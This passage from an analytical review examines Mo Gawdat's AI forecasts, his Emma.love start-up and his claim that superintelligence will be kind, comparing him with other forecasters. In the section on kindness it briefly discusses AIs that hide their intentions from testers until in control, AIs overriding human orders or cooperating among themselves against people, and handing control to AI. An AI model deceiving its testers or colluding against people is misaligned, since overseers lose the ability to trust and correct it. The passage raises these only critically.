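Gawdat's main example is his own company, Emma.love, an AI service that tries to find people the right partner and then guide them through the relationship. He told Bartlett that it consisted of himself, a colleague called Senad, another engineer and a lot of AIs, and that it would once have needed 350 developers. According to Sozai's transcript, it took six weeks to build and would have taken four years if he had started in 2022.

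These figures imply that 18 weeks of human work replaced 1,400 years of it, a reduction by a factor of about 4,000. AI has made programming much faster, but Gawdat's estimate of the work needed without it looks far too high. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and some 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. Gawdat also says that Emma changed direction four times in its first four weeks, which sounds like a young product, while a company with 350 developers usually has a mature one to maintain.

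Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about total employment. Nobody dismissed 350 developers because of Emma. Gawdat says that he and Senad are not interested in making money from it, so they probably would not have started the company if they had needed to pay 350 salaries instead of using AI. Other people can now start businesses they could not have afforded before, and some of them will hire staff. Customers who pay less for software can spend the difference elsewhere.

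None of this guarantees that jobs will survive. If each product needs a tenth as many programmers, the number of programming jobs stays the same only if people buy ten times as many products. Demand for software could conceivably grow that much, but demand for tax returns could not. Gawdat's other example, a call centre that cuts its agents from 2,000 to 1,800 by handing simple calls to AI, is closer to the way existing jobs disappear, though he told Bartlett that he had made up the numbers.

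### The utopia

After the dystopia, Gawdat expects machines to make almost everything at almost no cost. Energy will be nearly free, and people will be able to forage for an iPhone as hunter-gatherers foraged for berries. They will have what they need without working for it, in a society he calls "communism that functions". When Bartlett asked how he would fill his days, Gawdat suggested his dogs, the gym, books and, if he still enjoyed it, his business.

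Parts of this are not obviously utopian. The AI leaders Gawdat has in mind would not let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California. He also describes governments putting people in rooms one metre by three, where they sleep for 23 hours a day and live other lives through a headset. He finds this creepy compared with ordinary life, but later calls it the most humane way of handling a basic income, as long as nobody has to accept it. It is not clear that people would regain the freedom they had lost to powerful humans in the dystopia.

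People would reach this utopia by handing all important decisions to AI, at a point Gawdat calls the *second dilemma*. (The first dilemma is the race to build AI, which he used to call the first inevitable.) He told Bartlett that this handover, which most people see as the moment of greatest danger, is "our salvation", because human stupidity causes more trouble than machine intelligence ever will.

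Gawdat's fourth inevitable has changed. In the earlier version, machines become kind as they become intelligent. The version he gave in June 2026 also explains how they come to power. He argues that competition forces everyone to deploy the strongest AI, that intelligence minimizes waste and so avoids war, that more complex beings care for wider circles of others, and that separate AIs merge into one cooperating brain. This gives humans a smaller role as AI's parents than *Scary Smart* did, but Gawdat still wants to teach the machines. He hopes Emma will show them how much people care about love before they take charge.

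### Would the machines be kind?

Competition pushes people towards using AI, as Gawdat had argued in *Scary Smart*. In Info-Tech Research Group's transcript, he applies this to war, arguing that human generals are too slow to respond to an enemy whose missiles are controlled by AI. He then imagines a general who orders his AI to kill a million people. The AI asks why he is being so stupid and settles the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond.

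But an army would choose an AI that follows orders and replace one that negotiated with the enemy in an exercise, so the arms race would tend to eliminate the systems Gawdat is counting on to make peace. Those systems would survive only if they hid their intentions from testers until they were in control, which is one of the things AI safety researchers fear most.

Gawdat bases his argument about waste on physics. Entropy, the universe's tendency towards disorder, turns an untended garden into a jungle. He argues that intelligence restores order, and that more intelligent beings waste fewer resources restoring it. Someone who can build a business for $200,000, for example, will not choose to spend $1 million. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and lives, so he concludes that a superintelligent AI would not do it.

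Efficiency doesn't determine which goal to pursue, though, and someone can plan a massacre as efficiently as a business. Saving energy also doesn't imply keeping humans, who need food, heating and hospitals. Bartlett saw this at once and asked whether an efficient AI would object to his having children. Gawdat answered, much as he had in 2023, that life makes room for tigers by producing more prey. That may be true of life, but it replaces the premise that AI will avoid waste with the premise that it will want as much life as possible. Only the second premise gives an AI a reason to keep people. Evolution isn't efficient either, since nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct.

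The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general objection in 2012 as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to get what one wants. Learning more about the world improves that skill, but on this view it need not change one's final goals, so a system could understand human suffering perfectly and have no wish to prevent it.

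Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that superintelligent machines will be hostile. Some philosophers reject it because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Today's AI also learns from human writing, which may give it something like human concerns as it becomes more capable. Either argument could give Gawdat grounds for hope, but neither supports his claim that AI will have our interests in mind "by definition".

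His own evidence is mixed. He says the smartest people he knows want all species to continue, but he counts only those who are "not controlled by their ego", which excludes the counterexamples. He also describes a curve on which people do more good as they become more intelligent, until they are clever enough to run a country or a company but not clever enough to talk to their enemies, and then they do harm. The curve rises again at higher levels of intelligence, where he places superintelligence. If greater intelligence has already made things worse once, as he believes, the second rise is a guess, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

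The idea of widening circles has the same difficulty. Gawdat told Bartlett that he first thought of himself as Egyptian, then as Middle Eastern, then as one of 1.4 billion Muslims, and finally as human. Many people's sympathies do grow like this, but a mind capable of wide concern may still not act on it. Humans can care about whales they will never see, yet they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. Some intelligent animals, such as octopuses, also live mostly alone.

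Gawdat acknowledges that his one-brain theory is heavily contested. He concedes that as long as people give the orders, rival countries will tell their AIs to dominate. But he argues that an AI doesn't see itself as Chinese or American, and that even one told to cut humanity from 7 billion people to 1 would eventually decide that this was "the wrong objective". In the meantime he wants a "CERN of AI", named after the European physics laboratory where many countries share the work and the results. Shared development might well slow the arms race, but putting a single brain in charge of everything carries different risks. AIs that cooperate with each other might not cooperate with people, and if the only AI had bad aims, no rival could stop it. Bartlett was nearly persuaded by the idea of one AI leader for the world, but worried about unintended consequences.

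Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Gawdat answers such fears by arguing that human control will cause worse problems than AI control. He may be right that people are the more likely source of harm. But extinction, unlike a bad fifteen years, leaves no survivors to recover, so handing control to AI would have to be very safe to be the better bet.

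### Alive and Chasing Utopia

Gawdat is making the full case in *Alive*, which he wrote with Trixie, an AI persona he assembled from several language models. According to the retailer Booktopia, the book has three parts, on how we got here, the hard times ahead and the future utopia, and the second covers the seven areas of FACE RIPS. An earlier description on Apple Books also mentions a thirteen-step framework for coping with the changes.

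Trixie is the book's main novelty. Gawdat says it has editorial rights and a say in the book's direction, and that he prints its answers unedited. He once asked it to read the history in four languages and say whether Germany was developing an atomic bomb during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. Trixie answered that it was not, because the Germans had started but stopped after what Gawdat recalls as three and a half months. He concludes that fear drove America to build a weapon it did not need.

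Germany had indeed given up on building a bomb during the war by 1942, but its scientists worked on nuclear reactors until 1945, and the Allies did not learn how little those scientists had achieved until late 1944. The Americans could not have acted on the information in Trixie's answers because they could not check what their rival was doing. Gawdat gives the same reason for thinking that companies and countries won't stop building AI. Printing a chatbot's answers unedited is honest about where they came from, but it doesn't make them right. Gawdat also designed Trixie's persona, so its answers are not independent evidence on whether AI can be trusted.

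None of the listed editions of *Alive* had come out by late November 2026. Older listings, including one from the German bookseller Schweitzer, give a publication date of 15 October 2026 for a 288-page hardback. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln now lists the hardback, under the same ISBN, for 25 February 2027, with 400 pages and a new subtitle, *A Human's Survival Guide in the Age of AI*. The Australian e-book is due on 2 March 2027, and Schweitzer lists a trade paperback for January 2028. Gawdat had already published some of the text in instalments on Substack, where readers put questions to both him and Trixie.

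For his documentary, *Chasing Utopia*, Gawdat interviewed Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. He likes to retell how Tegmark could not stop laughing at chief executives who are eager to replace their staff with AI. Tegmark said they haven't noticed that AGI, as usually defined, could do their jobs too. However, a chief executive with a large shareholding would still have an income after losing the job, as few of the staff would.

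## His dated predictions, their results and other forecasters

According to The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat told Steven Bartlett in August 2025 that *Scary Smart* had been "shockingly accurate". Its general claims have held up well. Companies kept building AI, it became far more capable, and people used it to do harm. But the book's best-known number, the billionfold lead, is not due until 2049. Most of his dated predictions that can already be checked come from interviews and talks he has given since 2023.

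| Made | Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI "a billion times more intelligent than humans" (publisher's description of *Scary Smart*) | 2049 | Not due |
| May 2023 | AGI "smarter than humans by 2025 at the latest" | End of 2025 | Wrong, in the sense he then gave to AGI |
| June 2023 | The billionfold lead by 2045, with 2037 as a pivotal year | 2037 and 2045 | Not due |
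| June 2023 | AI will redefine the world: "We're talking 2025, 2026" | End of 2026 | True of AI itself, much less so of daily life |
| June 2023 | GPT-5 "could be within a few months" | Around the end of 2023 | Too early: OpenAI released it in August 2025 |
| June 2023 | Bartlett will interview an AI within two years | June 2025 | Technically possible by then, but too loose to score |
| 2023 | AGI between 2025 and 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
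| August 2025 | AGI by "2026, latest" | End of 2026 | Depends on the definition; he has since returned to 2027 |
| August 2025 | "a trillionaire before 2030" | End of 2029 | Right: Elon Musk, June 2026 |
| August 2025 | "escalating signs" of the dystopia | 2026 | He set no measure |
| August 2025 | "a clear slip in 27", then 12 to 15 years of dystopia | 2027, then about 2039 to 2042 | Not due |
| 2025 to 2026 | Serious job losses | 2027 | Not due |
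| September 2026 | A world unrecognisable compared with today's | End of 2027 | Not due |

Gawdat's clearest success is his prediction of a trillionaire. Musk became one when his company SpaceX went public, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. The IPO was on 12 June 2026, and by 24 June his fortune had shrunk to $957 billion, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk was the world's first trillionaire for 12 days*. Gawdat had expected "a new Elon Musk or Larry Ellison" to make the money from AI, but the first known trillionaire was Musk himself, and SpaceX builds rockets as well as AI. Others had also predicted a trillionaire. In 2024 Informa Connect Academy, a training company, predicted that Musk would become one in 2027. Gawdat also told Bartlett that he thought many unknown trillionaires already existed, which would mean his prediction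 was already true when he made it.

Gawdat's own later forecast counts against the prediction of radical change by 2026. In September 2026 he said the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027, which implies that it had not yet changed that much.

Gawdat's start date of 2027 has hardly changed. In his May 2023 speech, he dated AI's difficult teenage stage from 2027 to 2037. His end date is now later, because he told Bartlett that he counts the period "exactly as 12 to 15 years", which would end it between 2039 and 2042. When Bartlett asked why, he talked about war and money and did not explain the figure. Gizmodo's headline, *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, used only the upper figure.

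### The date of AGI

In May 2023 Gawdat said AGI would arrive by 2025 at the latest. At the Nordic Business Forum that year he gave a range of 2025 to 2027, according to the forum's summary. In August 2025 he recalled his earlier forecast as simply 2027, telling Bartlett, "At the time I said 2027, now I believe 2026, latest."

The new date of 2026 was a postponement, because his original deadline was 2025, which had less than five months left. That account made it seem that AI had outrun his forecast and he was bringing the date forward. In June 2026 he said he was "still sticking to" 2027, the date he had dropped the summer before, and added that his own AGI had already arrived.

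A drift of two years is small for a forecast of this kind. The bigger problem is that Gawdat's meaning of AGI changes. In 2023, he meant existing specialised networks joining into a brain massively more intelligent than any human. In August 2025, he meant a machine that is "better at everything than humans, including being a CEO" (Fortune, 2025). When he says his own AGI has already arrived, he must mean something weaker, perhaps an AI that beats one person at that person's work.

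An AI that outperforms most accountants and programmers but cannot fix a leaking pipe might already count as somebody's personal AGI, but it is not better than humans at everything. Gawdat told Bartlett in the same interview that robots would need another four to five years to replace manual labour as well as AI was already replacing mental labour. He did not say that "everything" meant only mental work, and if it includes physical work, he both predicted AGI for 2026 and ruled it out before about 2029.

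Small changes in wording can move these dates by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by fixing the terms beforehand. After Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had drawn up a list of five tasks, including answering questions about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer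 can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. He did not take the bet. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but they could at least agree on who had won.

Michael Davis, a law researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, complains that people who hype AI rely on the vagueness of words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy" (Davis, 2026). He was writing about hype in general, but the complaint also applies to Gawdat's use of "AGI". Gawdat said at the Nordic Business Forum that the precise date of AGI's arrival makes no real difference, because everyone should already be preparing. That is reasonable advice for a government, but it is less useful to someone choosing a three-year degree, and it gives nobody a way to judge whether he forecasts well.

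### Barcelona and the job figures

By September 2026 Gawdat was telling people to stop waiting for AGI. At a conference in Barcelona he said that most uses of AI need only a machine that outperforms the average colleague, which he thought already existed. He also said that constant talk of AGI mainly helps company valuations, because firms such as OpenAI have to raise enormous sums for data centres. His own forecasts had added to that talk for three years, and he did not exempt them from this criticism.

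Techblog (2026), a Greek technology site, headlined its report of the talk with his prediction that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. Much of the rest of the talk was more sober. Gawdat said that the news was full of AGI while ChatGPT still flattered its users in every answer, and that few businesses had AI agents doing real work. He also said that jobs were not vanishing, contrary to the headlines. Companies had mainly replaced call-centre staff, he said, and several had lost money and customers and brought people back.

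He had sounded very different thirteen months earlier, in August 2025. He listed paralegals, financial researchers, graphic designers and call-centre agents, and told Bartlett that it looked as if half of those jobs were "being replaced already". He had "no doubt" that in some occupations 10 to 50 per cent of people would lose their jobs.

Gawdat attributes the gap between headlines about AI and people's experience of it to a delay of about a year. He says people inside the industry already see what AI can do in mathematics, science and programming, and everyone else will see it once the software becomes easier to use, as happened when Windows and the Mac replaced typed commands. His example suggests a longer wait, because Apple released the Macintosh in 1984 and it took until about 2000 for half of American households to own a computer. AI has spread much faster than that, but a company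 that gives its staff a chatbot still has to reorganise its work before it can do without them.

Current job figures don't fit either version of Gawdat's account very well. A study by the labour-market researchers Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people companies never hired and see little sign that layoffs caused it.

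So Gawdat may have conceded too much in Barcelona. He was talking about workers whom companies had replaced, but companies can also cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. This mostly hurts people looking for a first office job, who don't appear in redundancy announcements. His hypothetical call centre could shrink this way without dismissing anyone.

The same figures fall far short of his 2025 claims. The missing 1.5 million jobs amount to about 1 per cent of American employment, and the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised around it, but interest rates had risen sharply and many technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. Other parts of the economy have grown, so the collapse in spending that Gawdat fears has not started.

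### Early on AI, less reliable on society

Gawdat was right that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. In 2021 he predicted that machines would overtake humans in about 2029. A year later, the AI researchers in Grace's survey did not give this an even chance until around 2060. Gawdat took his date from Ray Kurzweil, a better source than most commentators chose.

Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and reached a similar conclusion about forecasters. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent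 by September.

Company leaders were the exception, and Todd found them slightly too optimistic. Gawdat's dates are as optimistic as theirs or more so. He has judged the direction of AI well, but his dates have been too early. He expected GPT-5 about twenty months too soon, and the first date he gave for AGI passed without it.

Neither result is much evidence for his social forecasts. Todd scored predictions about things such as test results and revenue, and a forecaster could get those right but be wrong about whether the owners of AI will refuse to fund a basic income, or whether a superintelligent machine will be kind. Someone in 1995 could have foreseen billions of people online and still misjudged how the internet would affect politics.

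AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected, yet most employers still needed most of their staff. This suggests that advances in AI cause unemployment more slowly than Gawdat assumed in 2025. He could reply that the job losses are merely late, and 2027 will be a fair test of that if he says how large they have to be.

His forecast of dystopia is the hardest to test. He told Bartlett that signs of it had appeared in 2024, would escalate in 2026 and would become a clear slip in 2027, but he gave no threshold for any of these stages. Wars and new forms of surveillance occur in most years. A forecast of a specific unemployment rate, or of the number of countries that restrict travel or banking by automated scoring, could have been checked.

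His latest public remarks contain no dates. In Baku at the start of December 2026, he said that AI made possible "the ultimate abundance", according to *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (The Astana Times, 2026). He thought the main obstacle was institutions and culture, because those who run the present system have little reason to change it. He may be right, but this also means that if abundance does not arrive, its absence would not count against his view of the technology.

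### What others expect and recommend

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, largely agrees with Gawdat about jobs but is more precise. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. It should be clear by 2030 whether that forecast was right.

They differ more over what governments should do. Gawdat wants them to regulate how people use AI, but not how it is designed. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposes rules for the companies that build it, including outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

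The proposed wait addresses what Gawdat calls self-evolving AI and others call recursive self-improvement, which he says worries him more than AGI. He reasons that once the best engineer in the world is an AI, a company will use it to design the next AI, and every competitor will have to do the same. His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which AI models propose, test and refine computer code. He told Bartlett that it had improved Google's infrastructure by about 8 per cent, but asked him not to quote the number. Google's published figure was 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources, which is still a lot of computing. Amodei's remedy addresses this fear better than Gawdat's own, because punishing people who misuse AI would not stop companies from using AI to build better AI.

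Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that whole classes of jobs would go away, but in 2026 he backed away from his warnings about job losses. Gawdat also adjusted his forecast in Barcelona, still predicting the losses but moving them to 2027.

Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, is more optimistic than Gawdat about displaced workers. Gawdat recalls Diamandis and other friends telling him that Americans are resilient and will become entrepreneurs. Gawdat asked whether they seriously expected that of a truck driver replaced by an autonomous truck, or of a single mother with three jobs. It is a good question. Gawdat started a company with a few colleagues and many AIs, but he already had money and contacts, so his experience does not show that these workers could do the same.

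Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect the handover to AI that Gawdat calls salvation to kill everyone. In their 2025 book, they argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they want an international agreement to prevent anyone from building it. Like Gawdat, they believe that nobody controls what goals these systems develop. But he expects intelligence to lead to good values, while they think a superintelligent system could have almost any values.

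*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the book contains very little about how current systems work and only a vague argument that AI will develop preferences at odds with ours. Gawdat's case for kindness has the same gaps.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their book *AI Snake Oil*, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods far more slowly than inventors produce them. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither salvation nor extinction from AI. They recommend making society more resilient to shocks, and they distrust drastic controls on the technology.

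This view is the closest to what Gawdat described in Barcelona, when he spoke of scarce business agents and rehired call-centre staff. He expects the delay they have all noticed to last about a year, while they expect it to last decades, so evidence from 2027 and 2028 should favour one forecast fairly clearly. Fortune reports that Narayanan considers AI potentially transformative and that his "snake oil" criticism largely leaves out generative AI. He is criticising software that claims to predict people's futures, which hospitals, insurers and courts use to make serious decisions.

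### Critics, credentials and money

Bradley Wogsland bought *Scary Smart* after hearing Gawdat on a podcast. In a blog review, Wogsland (2023) objected that nobody can predict what lies beyond the singularity, since the machines will be smarter than we are, and that Gawdat "attempts to do just that".

Gawdat partly agrees with this objection. He told Bartlett that "Anyone that tells you they can predict the future is arrogant," in the same interview in which he predicted the next 15 years. He can defend his prediction of the early part of the dystopia because it depends on people whose habits he knows. The objection is much stronger against his prediction of utopia, which depends on minds that he says nobody can foresee.

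Bartlett suggested that people with podcasts would have forecast a dystopia when the tractor arrived, and asked whether this was another such moment. "It could be," Gawdat answered. "I'm begging that I'm wrong." He then asked for a scenario in which things turn out well, which shifts the burden of proof to those who disagree with him.

His credentials are a fair subject for criticism because he relies on them. In his May 2023 speech he spoke for "every one of us who coded one of those things", meaning AI systems, although his posts at Google were commercial. His commercial experience gives him some insight into how companies behave under competition, the best-supported part of his argument, but no special knowledge of what goals a superintelligence would have.

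He also has money at stake. Gawdat earns money from books and talks about AI, has a documentary to promote and hosts a podcast. Info-Tech Research Group lists his post at Bartlett's marketing agency. In Barcelona he said Emma.love, his matchmaking start-up, was worth $100 million shortly before its planned launch on 1 October. He said it would once have needed about 400 engineers; a year earlier he had said 350.

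"You follow the money, not what the person is saying," Gawdat told Bartlett about Altman. Following the money can explain why somebody repeats a claim, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Gawdat's own financial interests also conflict, since alarm about AI helps him sell books and fill conference halls, while his start-up does better if people trust AI with their love lives.
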